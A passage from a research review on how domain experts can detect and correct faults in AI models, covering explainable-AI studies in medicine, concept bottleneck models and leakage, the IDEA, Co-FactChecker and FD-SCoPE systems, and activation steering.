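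Studies need a comparison with no explanation, because otherwise researchers could credit the explanation with gains that came from the prediction. In the top row of the table, clinicians who saw the standard model with heatmaps gained 4.4 points, but 2.9 of those came with the prediction alone. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar pattern among 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap added, but the heatmap's improvement over the prediction alone was not significant. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), predictions generally improved people's decisions on two real datasets, but the evidence that adding explanations helped further was inconclusive.

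Studies also need to include wrong advice from the model. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a favourable result, but every piece of diagnostic advice in the study was correct, so an explanation that persuaded clinicians to accept anything would have produced perfect accuracy. Average accuracy can hide the same problem even when some advice is wrong. If doctors are right in 73% of cases and a model in 90%, an explanation that makes them follow the model blindly raises their accuracy by 17 points, but they catch none of its errors. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) notes that most papers focus on measuring understanding, trust and performance. A study could report all three and still omit how often people caught the model's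 mistakes.

### Faults nobody has been told about

The clinicians in the Michigan trial were not looking for a model that read age from bones. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much it matters whether people know which fault to look for in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands. Some models learned to rely on a hospital's tag, which had been pasted onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. Others learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

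To confirm that a model had learned the fault, the researchers added the tag to images that the model had placed in an age group other than pre-puberty. They called a model faulty if the tag moved more than 85% of these images to the pre-puberty group, and sound if each of the planted signals moved fewer than 10%.

They then compared heatmaps from the faulty and sound models using a similarity score. Two random images score close to 0, and anything above 0.75 is high. When an image contained the tag, the faulty model's heatmaps resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, scoring from 0.65 to 0.81 depending on the method. Someone who already suspected the tag could have used these heatmaps to confirm the suspicion.

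However, heatmaps of the sound model on the same tagged images also resembled the tag-only map, with scores from 0.46 to 0.61. They highlighted the tag even though the model was ignoring it, so an expert who trusted them would have wrongly objected to the model. The method that best showed a real fault was also the most prone to this false alarm. For the blurred background, no method worked reliably, even when the fault was known.

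A user who doesn't know about the tag may only inspect ordinary images without it, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps then don't reveal the fault. Their results are less clear-cut, because for three of the four methods, the similarity between the faulty and sound models' heatmaps of ordinary hands was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's own scale. The maps did differ, but a user normally has no sound copy of the model for comparison, and an unusual heatmap of an untagged hand would not lead her to think of a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) scores explanation methods differently and is more favourable, arguing that some of them may be effective for detecting unknown faults.

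Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for deployment. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants had a warning about possible misleading signals and others did not. These are the median ratings:

| Shown with the predictions | No warning: sound model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: sound model | Warning: faulty model |
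|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty model when participants were not warned, and only the group shown the importance of named concepts did when they were. This display tests how much a prediction depends on concepts that someone has listed in advance, so it could expose the misleading signal only because that signal was on the list.

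The table shows that, even without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concepts rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two equally. The explanations may therefore have helped slightly, by making people uneasy about the faulty model. But a middling rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from deploying a model, and it doesn't identify a fault for an interpretability agent to repair.

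None of these participants needed specialist knowledge, but Adebayo and colleagues write that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise. A radiologist knows at once that a hospital tag has no bearing on the age of a bone, but her expertise may help less with noticing that the model uses the tag.

### Choosing between two models

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tested whether specialists could recognise bad reasoning in their own field. Their models predicted whether patients would survive ten years after prostate cancer treatment. A model trained in the usual way sometimes predicted better survival for a more advanced tumour, with everything else unchanged. Using a survey of five clinicians, the researchers identified nine variables, including age and tumour stage, for which a higher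 value should never raise predicted survival. They built these rules into a second version of the model.

When trained on about 68,000 patients, the two versions ranked patients by their chance of survival equally well. The fault therefore did not show in the accuracy figures, and someone had to find it in the model's behaviour.

The researchers next trained pairs of models on 400 patients each and asked six clinicians to compare them. For each patient, a clinician saw two bar charts, one per model, with the five most influential variables and the direction of their effects. The clinician picked the chart that showed the better prediction, without knowing how the models differed. Each clinician judged 36 patients after watching a ten-minute video and answering questions about how to read the charts.

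Overall, the clinicians picked the model that followed the clinical rules 47.7% of the time, and the confidence interval of 41.2% to 54.2% includes the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had selected pairs of models with large differences, which should have made the choice easier. The clinicians' average confidence was about 2.6 out of 5 whichever model they chose.

Vallon and colleagues instead emphasise that clinicians picked the better model more often when the two models' explanations for a patient differed more. Each unit of difference multiplied the odds of picking the better model by about 1.34 (*p* = 0.031). They describe this as first evidence that clinicians can tell such models apart, which would let developers train a model on clinicians' preferences. But because the overall rate was no better than chance, the trend also suggests that clinicians leaned towards the worse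 model when the explanations were similar. Training on those preferences could teach a model the wrong behaviour.

The charts may not have been suited to revealing this fault. A bar chart might show that a patient's tumour stage lowered his predicted survival, but not that a more advanced stage would have lowered it less. Seeing that requires changing the stage while keeping everything else the same. The researchers' own graphs of average predicted survival at each stage show the fault as lines that rise where they should fall, but the six clinicians did not compare the models on such graphs. Each patient was also assigned to only one clinician, so the experiment can't show whether the clinicians would have agreed with each other. Clinicians who compared explanations of intensive care predictions barely agreed.

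### Explanations that persuade

Barez's GP would read sentences instead of charts or heatmaps, and text has a particular risk. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. None reported a job that made them an expert in student support. For each of 15 students, participants made a prediction, saw an AI system's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. The system was correct about 73% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts had influenced it, shown as highlighting in the student's data, a bar chart or text.

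The participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before the system's suggestion to 72.3% after it, but they would have done at least as well by following the system every time.

When the suggestion contradicted their first choice, participants switched to it in 48% of cases if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. So they could tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent, but they also gave up right answers for wrong ones, which researchers call over-reliance.

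Text was the most persuasive format, multiplying the odds of switching by 6.5 compared with no explanation, although this estimate is very uncertain (confidence interval about 2 to 22). It also quadrupled the time people spent on the suggestion. Among participants with no experience of AI who read texts, 76.7% switched when the suggestion was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The text made them more trusting but hardly helped them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The gap was much wider among participants with experience of AI, who switched in 51.1% of cases when the suggestion was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

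These comparisons come from an unplanned, exploratory analysis. The people who read text explanations also took part in a later round than those who saw no explanation, and got suggestions from a different AI system, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

Spillner and colleagues found, almost by accident, that most participants did not read explanations carefully. They hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the plainly incorrect answer, and 87% of participants missed it. For every participant who missed it, the system's suggestion had matched their first choice. Across the whole experiment, participants spent about half as long on suggestions that matched their first choice as on those that didn't.

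This is a serious problem for auditing, because a GP who already thinks a patient is too old for surgery has little reason to read why the model advises against it, so she misses an error she shares with the model. The 34% figure excludes such errors because it covers only suggestions that contradicted the participant's first choice. Participants almost never moved away from a suggestion that matched their first choice, so the true error detection rate must be lower than the 66% this figure implies.

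*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) compared explanations produced by people, by ChatGPT and by two methods that highlight influential words in a question-answering task. The 136 participants found highlighting by people more helpful than highlighting by machines, but those who trusted the model and its explanations more did worse at the task. Pafla and colleagues suggest that a helpful explanation can lower performance when it supports a wrong answer. An auditing system needs explanations that help specialists see when a recommendation is weak.

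### Where experts did find faults

Dermatologists have used a different kind of explanation to find faults in real classifiers. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. A generative model altered photographs of skin until a classifier changed its answer. Dermatologists then compared the versions and described the differences in medical terms. The classifiers relied partly on patterns of pigment in the spot, as dermatologists do, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

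Colour balance would have been hard to reveal with a heatmap, because it is a property of the whole picture and has no location to highlight. Two versions of the same photograph make it visible. They also show what would change the classifier's answer, which the bar charts in the prostate study did not show.

The dermatologists also had a different task. They described what had changed between images rather than accepting or rejecting a diagnosis under time pressure, so there was no recommendation to influence them. They saw many examples from the same classifier, so they could notice patterns that a doctor with one patient could easily miss. Their expertise helped because a layperson might see that the pigment and the background had both changed without knowing which of them matters in melanoma.

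The audit does not provide an error detection rate, because the researchers had not planted the faults and had no complete list of them. A generative model can also change several properties at once, so a dermatologist's description is a hypothesis about the classifier that still needs testing.

Once an audit has found a weakness, doctors can be warned about it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave each of 225 online workers one of three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. One group worked alone. A second had an AI system that they knew was 90% accurate overall. A third had the same system and knew the same figure, but whenever an item was of a type the system handled badly, they also saw a note stating its accuracy on that type.

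The notes helped people correct the model's failures and made them rely on it more for items without a note, where it was more accurate. An explanation should widen the gap between how often people detect errors and how often they raise false alarms, and the notes did this, although they describe where the model fails and not why. The benefit depended on how obvious the failures already were and on whether people could supply the right answer once they knew the model was wrong. Specialists should be better at supplying that answer.

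For the surgery model, such a note might read "often too cautious for fit patients over 70". The GP would then know what to look for, as the more successful participants in Adebayo's study did. If she still objects to a recommendation, the agent could investigate her objection and change the model only if tests on other patients confirm the fault. The 90 false alarms in the invented example would use up computing time and somewhat annoy the GP, but would not alter anyone else's treatment.

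## Corrections to factors and concepts the expert can read

In Barez's loop, the GP's objection starts a search for the parts of the network that made the recommendation depend on age. If the search finds the wrong parts, the repair changes the wrong thing. Some researchers avoid the search by building the system so that every decision passes through a concept layer, a list of named factors such as "over 70" or "strong vital signs". The expert can read the list and change it directly.

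### Overwriting a concept

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits a neural network into two parts. The first, *g*, turns an input *x* into a list of concepts. The second, *f*, computes the prediction *f*(*g*(*x*)) from that list alone.

In one medical example, the model takes a knee X-ray, identifies ten findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and uses them to predict the severity of arthritis. If the model reports a bone spur that the radiologist can see is only a flaw in the image, she can change that value, and the model recalculates the severity from the corrected findings. She can also change a value as a test, for instance to see whether the model would still predict severe arthritis without the spur.

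To build such a model, developers resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit for each concept. They need training examples labelled with the concepts as well as the right answers. In the version that trains both parts together, training minimises

$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises wrong concepts, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

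Restricting the model to named concepts reduced its accuracy little or not at all. On the X-rays, the restricted model's typical error was 0.418 grades of severity, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, where the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour, it misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. When the researchers simulated an expert by replacing some of the wrong concepts with the right ones, accuracy rose well above that of the ordinary network.

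Both tasks suit the method unusually well. Radiologists already use the ten findings to grade arthritis. In the bird data, the researchers gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so a fully corrected list nearly identifies the species. Doctors have no comparable list that determines whether a 72-year-old should have surgery.

Overwriting a concept also wouldn't solve the GP's problem. It corrects a wrong value, but her model has the right age for the patient and gives it too much weight. She would have to enter a false age to get the right recommendation, and the next 72-year-old would get the same bad advice. The fault is in *f*. In the bird model, *f* is a weighted sum whose weights someone could change, but in the X-ray model it is a small neural network with no single weight for each concept.

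### Information that slips past the names

The second part of the model receives each concept as a number, which can encode more information than the concept's name suggests. Suppose one concept is "high surgical risk", and any value above 0.5 means yes. During training, *g* could learn to output 0.9 for high-risk patients under 70 and 0.8 for older ones, and *f* could learn to treat 0.8 as a stronger reason against surgery than 0.9. The GP would see "high risk" in both cases and have no sign that age was involved. If she overwrote the value with 0 or 1, she would also delete the information about age.

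Researchers call this leakage. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), it tends to occur when the named concepts are not enough to predict the answer, because the model stores the missing information in those concepts. Raising *λ* reduces leakage, but if *λ* is too high, the model may learn its main task poorly. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an extreme case in which a model predicts accurately from concepts that are uninformative about the answer.

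Developers can round every concept to yes or no before it reaches *f*. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) considers this remedy ad hoc. Rounding removes the extra information carried by the difference between 0.8 and 0.9, but such a strict bottleneck loses accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Other developers therefore let the extra information through. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that this leakage can be harmless if overwriting a concept doesn't destroy the leaked information and the information about each concept stays in that concept's own part of the layer.

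Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that formal versions of these conditions don't guarantee that a true correction helps. They measure the harm from correcting a set of concepts *S* as

$$\eta(S)=\mathcal{R}_S-\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$$

where *R<sub>S</sub>* is the model's expected error after the correction and *R*<sub>∅</sub> is its expected error before. A positive value means that replacing wrong concepts with right ones made the predictions worse. The proof constructs cases that come as close to meeting the conditions as one likes, yet in which the harm exceeds any chosen limit. It doesn't show how common such cases are, but in the team's experiments, harm was associated with incomplete lists of concepts.

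Partial corrections are a particular risk, because no doctor will check hundreds of concepts. Suppose a model counts one point each for frailty and heart disease, and advises against surgery at one point or more. It has wrongly recorded a patient as frail and missed her heart disease. The two mistakes cancel out, so the model correctly advises against surgery. If her GP corrects only the frailty, the total drops to zero and the model recommends surgery despite her heart disease.

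Verghese and colleagues found that training a model to predict well once every concept is correct doesn't reliably prevent partial corrections from making predictions worse. They added a penalty for any single correction that increases the error. Training with both objectives made harmful partial corrections much rarer and less severe, with no loss of accuracy. A hospital buying a model with a concept layer should therefore ask what happens when a doctor corrects only one value.

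### Fraud analysts as teachers

Few organisations have data labelled with concepts. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) works around this with a system called JOEL. It predicts concepts such as "suspicious email" and "good customer history", then uses them to decide whether an online payment is fraudulent.

The team had 9.3 million payments labelled only as fraudulent or legitimate. They defined concepts with fraud analysts and linked them to the fixed rules in the retailer's older fraud system. For example, if a customer had tried several cards in a week, the payment got the labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". JOEL learned to predict these automatic labels well, with an average AUC of 0.84. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random payment with the concept above a random payment without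 it, so guessing gives 0.5.

Three analysts then reviewed 1,561 payments and selected the concepts behind their decisions. JOEL's average AUC against the analysts' labels was only 0.539, so the automatic labels had captured little of how the analysts think. After further training on 1,000 of the reviews, it reached 0.613 on the other 561. The published figures for the twelve concepts average slightly less, 0.533 before and 0.597 after. More than half of the net gain came from one concept, "suspicious items", and AUC fell for four of the twelve.

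Balayan and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have understood some concepts differently, and propose using only feedback on which several analysts agree. The analysts were 60% to 64% accurate in a small trial, which also limits what the model could learn from them. The paper gives no figure for fraud detection after the feedback, so it is unclear whether better concepts improved decisions.

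Feedback from JOEL's analysts becomes training data, as in systems that retrain on marked explanations. The analysts can't edit the concept layer directly, and an analyst who corrects one concept can't predict how retraining will change the others.

### Changing how much a factor counts

The IDEA system (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the expert change the weight of a factor, as the GP wants to do. It builds a small, readable model from a language model's answers and uses the small model to make the decisions.

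Setup begins with a type of decision, such as whether to approve a loan. A language model describes 20 situations that would lead to a given outcome, then condenses them into a few yes-or-no factors, such as stable employment. It checks that each factor helps to separate the outcomes and that the list covers everything relevant. The language model then rates how likely approval is under each of up to 256 combinations of factors. It uses a seven-step scale of phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", because language models use such phrases more consistently than exact probabilities.

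IDEA fits a logistic model to these answers:

$$P(O=1\mid \mathbf{f})=\sigma\Big(\alpha+\sum_{j}\beta_j f_j+\sum_{i<j}\gamma_{ij}f_if_j\Big)$$

Here *f<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if factor *j* is favourable and 0 if it isn't, *α* is a baseline, and *β<sub>j</sub>* is the factor's coefficient. The *γ<sub>ij</sub>* adjust for pairs of factors that count for more or less together than they do separately. The sum in brackets is the log-odds of approval, and *σ* turns it into a probability. Nobody knows in advance what probability a phrase like "likely" stands for, so the fitting procedure alternates between estimating these probabilities and the coefficients until both stop changing.

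The language model reads a new application and marks each factor as favourable, unfavourable or unknown. It then fills in the unknown factors 50 times in plausible combinations, and IDEA averages the resulting probabilities.

A coefficient is hard to interpret because its effect on the probability depends on the other factors. IDEA therefore also gives the average marginal effect, which is how much the probability changes when factor *k* switches from 0 to 1, averaged over all combinations of the other factors:

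$$\text{AME}_k=\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{\mathbf{x}_{-k}}\Big[P(O=1\mid f_k=1,\mathbf{x}_{-k})-P(O=1\mid f_k=0,\mathbf{x}_{-k})\Big]$$

*N* is the number of factors, and **x**<sub>−k</sub> is one combination of all factors except *k*.

Suppose a model of the surgery decision has a baseline of −2 and only two factors: strong vital signs (coefficient 1.5) and age under 70 (coefficient 2.5). On average, being under 70 raises the probability of a recommendation for surgery by 50 percentage points, while strong vital signs raise it by 26. The GP decides that vital signs should count twice as much as age. IDEA searches for coefficients that meet this condition, keep the average log-odds the same, and change the effects of any other factors as little as possible. One solution lowers the coefficient for age to 0.8 and raises the baseline to −1.15, which makes the average effects 17 points for age and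 35 for vital signs.

| Patient | Probability before the edit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 70, strong vital signs | 88% | 76% |
| Under 70, weak vital signs | 62% | 41% |
| 70 or over, strong vital signs | 38% | 59% |
| 70 or over, weak vital signs | 12% | 24% |

The model now recommends surgery for the fit 72-year-old. It also advises against surgery for younger patients with weak vital signs, which the GP may not have intended. She can see this side effect in the table before she approves the edit. If she had edited a large network instead, she would have to rely on testing it with other patients. The table doubles with each added factor, so ten factors would need 1,024 rows.

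### The loan example

He et al. illustrate an edit with a loan application that has a 21.6% chance of approval. An expert decides that credit history should not count and sets its coefficient to zero, which raises the chance to 52.3%. The log-odds rise by about 1.38, from −1.29 to 0.09, so the odds of approval roughly quadruple.

This example doesn't fit the published formula. Elsewhere in the paper, the coefficient for a positive credit history in loan decisions is +1.43. With factors coded as 0 and 1, a poor credit history adds nothing to the sum, so deleting the coefficient would leave the sum unchanged for applicants with a poor history and lower it by 1.43 for those with a good one. The rise would make sense if the model coded a poor history as −1, because deleting the term would then add 1.43, which is close to 1.38.

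Because of how the published formula codes credit history, ignoring that factor means treating every applicant as if their history were poor, so a bank would lend to fewer people unless someone also raised the baseline.

### What the edits fixed and what they may have broken

Editing a coefficient is much more reliable than giving the language model an instruction. He et al. told language models to ignore a factor, but 57% to 94% of its influence remained. None remained with IDEA, though this is guaranteed because deleting the factor's term removes its influence.

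The guarantee covers only the formula. The language model still reads the whole application, including the credit history, when it judges the other factors and fills in unknown ones. It might be less likely to assume stable employment for an applicant who has defaulted before. The experiment held the other factors constant, so it couldn't detect this.

He and colleagues also tested IDEA with three domain experts. The experts first ranked the factors by importance without seeing the coefficients, and their shared ranking was close to IDEA's, with an average correlation of 0.83. They then looked at 100 cases that IDEA had got wrong and edited the model by deleting factors they considered irrelevant or adding missing ones. The edits corrected 38 cases. Giving equivalent written feedback to a language model with a chain-of-thought prompt corrected 12.

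All 100 cases were IDEA's errors, and each had only two possible answers. An edit that changed the answer therefore always corrected it, and no edit could lower the score. He and colleagues did not retest the predictions that had been right. At IDEA's best average accuracy of 78.6%, 1,000 cases would include about 214 errors, and correcting 38% of them would add about 81 correct answers. That gain would disappear if the same edits also changed just over 10% of the 786 answers that were already correct.

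The comparison with written feedback is also less clear than it looks, because the paper doesn't report how many of these cases the chain-of-thought prompt initially answered correctly. Only two of the five datasets, on loans and share prices, come from professional fields. The other three test common sense, planning and reasoning about time. On the loans, IDEA's best accuracy was 68.9%, but 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good credit risks, so approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate.

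It is also unclear how well the fitted model represents the language model, because He and colleagues don't report how often IDEA and the language model reach the same decision. The two must differ in some cases, since IDEA was right 78.6% of the time and the same language model, asked directly, was right 73.2% of the time. He and colleagues did check whether the language models' answers were consistent with each other, and found that a combination with more favourable factors got an equally or more favourable answer in 87.6% of comparisons.

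The coefficients therefore explain IDEA's decisions, not the language model's. That is enough for a bank that uses IDEA to decide on loans. But if its staff also ask the language model directly, the expert's correction doesn't affect its answers.

Editing the coefficients also can't fix a case that the language model has misread. Such misreadings accounted for 32% of the errors the team analysed for its largest model and 58% for its smallest. In one case, an executive dismissed a proposal without looking at the data, but the smallest model recorded that the executive had evaluated it thoroughly. An expert would have to overwrite that factor by hand, as the radiologist does with the bone spur.

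### Editing the reasoning text

An expert can also read the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. *Co-FactChecker* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) lets fact-checkers correct this text. In one example, the model wrongly judged a claim true because it confused a ban on assault weapons with a ban on all guns. Fact-checkers object in ordinary language, and a smaller language model turns each objection into an edit that deletes a step, rewrites it, or adds guidance at the end. The original model then continues from the edited text to a new verdict.

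In a normal conversation, a mistaken step stays in the text the model works from, no matter how clearly the fact-checker rejects it. Sahnan and colleagues prove that editing can lead to lower error than conversation, assuming that a mistake left in the text always has some influence on the verdict.

Their experiments support this only weakly. They used 987 claims from fact-checking websites and another 172 that were neither fully true nor fully false. A language model with access to the published fact-checks played the expert. The scores are F1 scores, which penalise both wrong labels and missed ones, and 1 is perfect:

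| Method | General claims | Ambiguous claims |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Feedback in conversation | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Editing | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Editing, but only by adding guidance | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The confidence intervals for the difference between editing and conversation both include zero. Deleting and rewriting steps added only 0.01 or 0.02, although according to the proof they should be the main advantage. On the ambiguous claims, editing's lead over conversation also shrank from 0.08 with a 14-billion-weight model to 0.02 with a 70-billion-weight one.

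Two professional fact-checkers and three researchers tried both methods on 14 claims. Overall they preferred editing, but rated the practical usefulness of working with the model at 3.3 out of 5. One participant found that the editor had misunderstood the feedback and made the wrong edits, after which the reasoning was hard to correct. Barez's interpretability agent could misunderstand a GP in the same way. Deleting a bad step also may not remove its influence on the answer, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind that answer.

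### Corrections that become rules

Co-FactChecker's edits apply to one claim. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes FD-SCoPE, a system that keeps corrections for later use. It answers questions about a table of 159 cancer trial records. A clinician might ask which platinum drug each trial used, when the table contains only a free-text description of the treatment. A language model writes a query that selects the trials, and a short program works out the drug. The clinician can inspect both the query and the program.

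When a clinician corrects some of the answers, the language model writes a program that reproduces the corrections. If there are enough corrections, the system holds back 30% for testing and accepts the program only if it matches at least 90% of the held-back corrections and at least 90% of the rest. It then reuses the program for later questions of the same kind.

Corrections on 299 questions produced 24 programs. On 1,201 other questions, the F1 score for the derived answers rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. When the corrections came from only half of the trials, accuracy on the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the programs generalized beyond the corrected answers.

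Unlike IDEA's test, this experiment also covered questions the system had already answered well. Scores rose by more than a percentage point on ten of the 31 kinds of question and hardly changed on 20. But on 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which restrict a tumour's blood supply, the score fell from 100% to 5.9%, because the system reused a program written for a related kind of question. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must approve each program. The expert would also need to check where the system applies it, because a correct program can give wrong answers to a different kind of question.

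The corrections in the study came from reference answers that the researchers had generated with their own functions, so the language model always had a consistent rule to find. No clinician used the system. Clinicians make mistakes and disagree, so their corrections would be harder to turn into a program.

### A language model with built-in concepts

The company Guide Labs built a concept layer into Steerling-8B, a general language model, so that all the model's text passes through named concepts. Developers can steer ordinary models with sparse autoencoder features, but they have to find those features after training.

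Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes two ways to correct Steerling-8B while it runs. An operator can suppress the concepts that are active during a harmful answer or copy the concept pattern of a refusal onto a harmful prompt. According to the company, these methods reduced the share of test prompts that produced harmful answers from 80% to 29% and did better than fine-tuning another model of similar size on 10,000 examples.

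These are Guide Labs' own figures, and the company acknowledges that it has only begun to test how reliable the method is. Copying a refusal onto a prompt should make the model refuse whatever the prompt contains, so harmful prompts have to be identified some other way. The company doesn't report how often the corrected model refused harmless requests, and no domain experts took part.

### Corrections without access to the weights

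For a hospital that can only send queries to a closed model, IDEA and FD-SCoPE offer an alternative to prompts and fine-tuning, because they keep the part that the expert corrects outside the language model:

| System | What the expert changes | What the change affects | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | The value of a concept | One case | A model trained with concept labels |
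| JOEL | The labels for retraining | All later cases | The network itself |
| IDEA | The weight of a factor | All later decisions of that type | Queries only |
| Co-FactChecker | A step of written reasoning | One claim | A model that shows its reasoning and can continue from an edited version |
| FD-SCoPE | A stored program or query | Later questions of the same kind | Queries only |
| Steerling-8B | The strength of a concept | Any output for which the change is switched on | Control over the running model |

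IDEA takes more computation than asking the model directly. With six factors, it needs about 84 queries to set up a type of decision and 56 for each new case. With a small language model, running the queries one after another took 18 seconds per case, compared with less than a second for asking directly. That delay is acceptable for a loan or a planned operation. However, someone has to repeat the setup for every type of decision, so experts can't use IDEA to correct a general medical assistant as a whole.

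### Only what has a name

When the GP lowers the coefficient for age, she can calculate exactly how the edit affects every combination of factors, and she can undo it by restoring the old number. This is the best argument for a concept layer, but it applies only to the factors on the list.

He and colleagues asked three credit analysts to name the factors that matter for a loan. The analysts listed nine and the language model seven, with six in common. The language model left out the applicant's existing relationship with the bank, regional economic conditions and the quality of the guarantor. Adding these improved accuracy by 2.3%. In one case, the applicant had been a customer for 15 years, but the model had no factor for this, so it couldn't count in the applicant's favour. Larger gaps reduce accuracy more. Removing half of the factors lowered it from 68.9% to 54.1% on the loans.

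Experts are well placed to fill this kind of gap because they know what should matter in their field. They are much less likely to notice an unnamed influence that should not matter. For example, a radiologist can't remove "hospital tag" from a list that doesn't include it. In a strict bottleneck, the tag could affect the prediction only by distorting a named concept, but leakage gives it another route. In IDEA, it could affect how the language model interprets the case. He and colleagues inspected the factors in 300 cases and found none that were biased or spurious. But they checked only the factors' names, and "stable employment" would pass even if the language model's assessment of it depended partly on the applicant's postcode.

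## Corrections to the network's weights and activations

In an ordinary language model, the influence of age is spread across the network rather than set by a coefficient that a GP could lower. The interpretability agent therefore has to decide where to change the network and by how much. The GP's instruction in Barez's surgery example, "Fix the age bias", doesn't specify either.

### What the instruction leaves open

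Age does make many operations riskier, so a model that ignored it completely would have a new fault. When the GP complains that age counts too much, she could mean several things, and all of them would give her fit 72-year-old his operation. His case therefore can't show which one she has in mind, but other patients can, as in this invented example:

| What the GP may mean | Fit, aged 72 | Fit, aged 90 | Frail, aged 72 |
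|---|---|---|---|
| Age should count half as much | Surgery | No surgery | No surgery |
| Age should not count for fit patients | Surgery | Surgery | No surgery |
| Age should never count | Surgery | Surgery | Surgery |

Barez wants the agent to ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous, but he doesn't say how ambiguous it must be. A sensible rule would be to ask whenever the possible meanings lead to different recommendations for realistic patients. The agent can then put the question in clinical terms. If the GP would operate on the frail 72-year-old, she means that age should never count. If not, her answer about the fit 90-year-old shows which of the other two meanings she intends. The agent should also ask whether her complaint covers other operations, since age may matter more for heart surgery than for a cataract.

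### Changing activations while the model runs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that adjusting activations requires no training of the target model. Whoever runs the model can also switch the adjustment off.

The simplest way to steer is to add a vector. The agent runs the model on records of old and young patients, averages the activations in each group, and takes the difference:

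$$\mathbf{v}=\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{old}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{young}},\qquad \mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here **h** is the model's activation for the current patient, **h′** is the steered activation, and *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* makes the patient seem younger to the rest of the network. The method needs only two sets of example records, but they must be well matched. If the old patients in the examples are also sicker, **v** also includes illness, and subtracting it makes the model underestimate illness.

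The agent can also use a sparse autoencoder to change a single feature. It splits the activation into features, sets one of them to a chosen value *c*, and puts the activation back together. This is called clamping. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use in *Steering LLMs?*, the last step also restores whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Everything except the chosen feature then cancels out, which leaves

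$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+(c-a)\,\mathbf{d}$$

where *a* is the feature's activation before the change and **d** is its direction. Clamping therefore adds a vector too, but the length of the vector depends on the patient.

A third option is to multiply the feature's activation by a constant. Suppose a feature represents old age, with an activation of 0 for a 40-year-old, 4 for a 60-year-old and 6 for a 72-year-old. The table shows what each operation does to these values:

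| Operation | Aged 40 | Aged 60 | Aged 72 | Gap between 40 and 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Subtract 3 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Clamp to 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Halve | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If the model's support for surgery falls in a straight line as this value rises, the last column measures how much age matters. Subtracting a fixed amount raises support for surgery for every patient but leaves the difference between young and old patients the same. Clamping removes that difference, and at this setting it also makes the model treat the 40-year-old as slightly old. If the GP meant that age should count half as much, only halving does what she asked.

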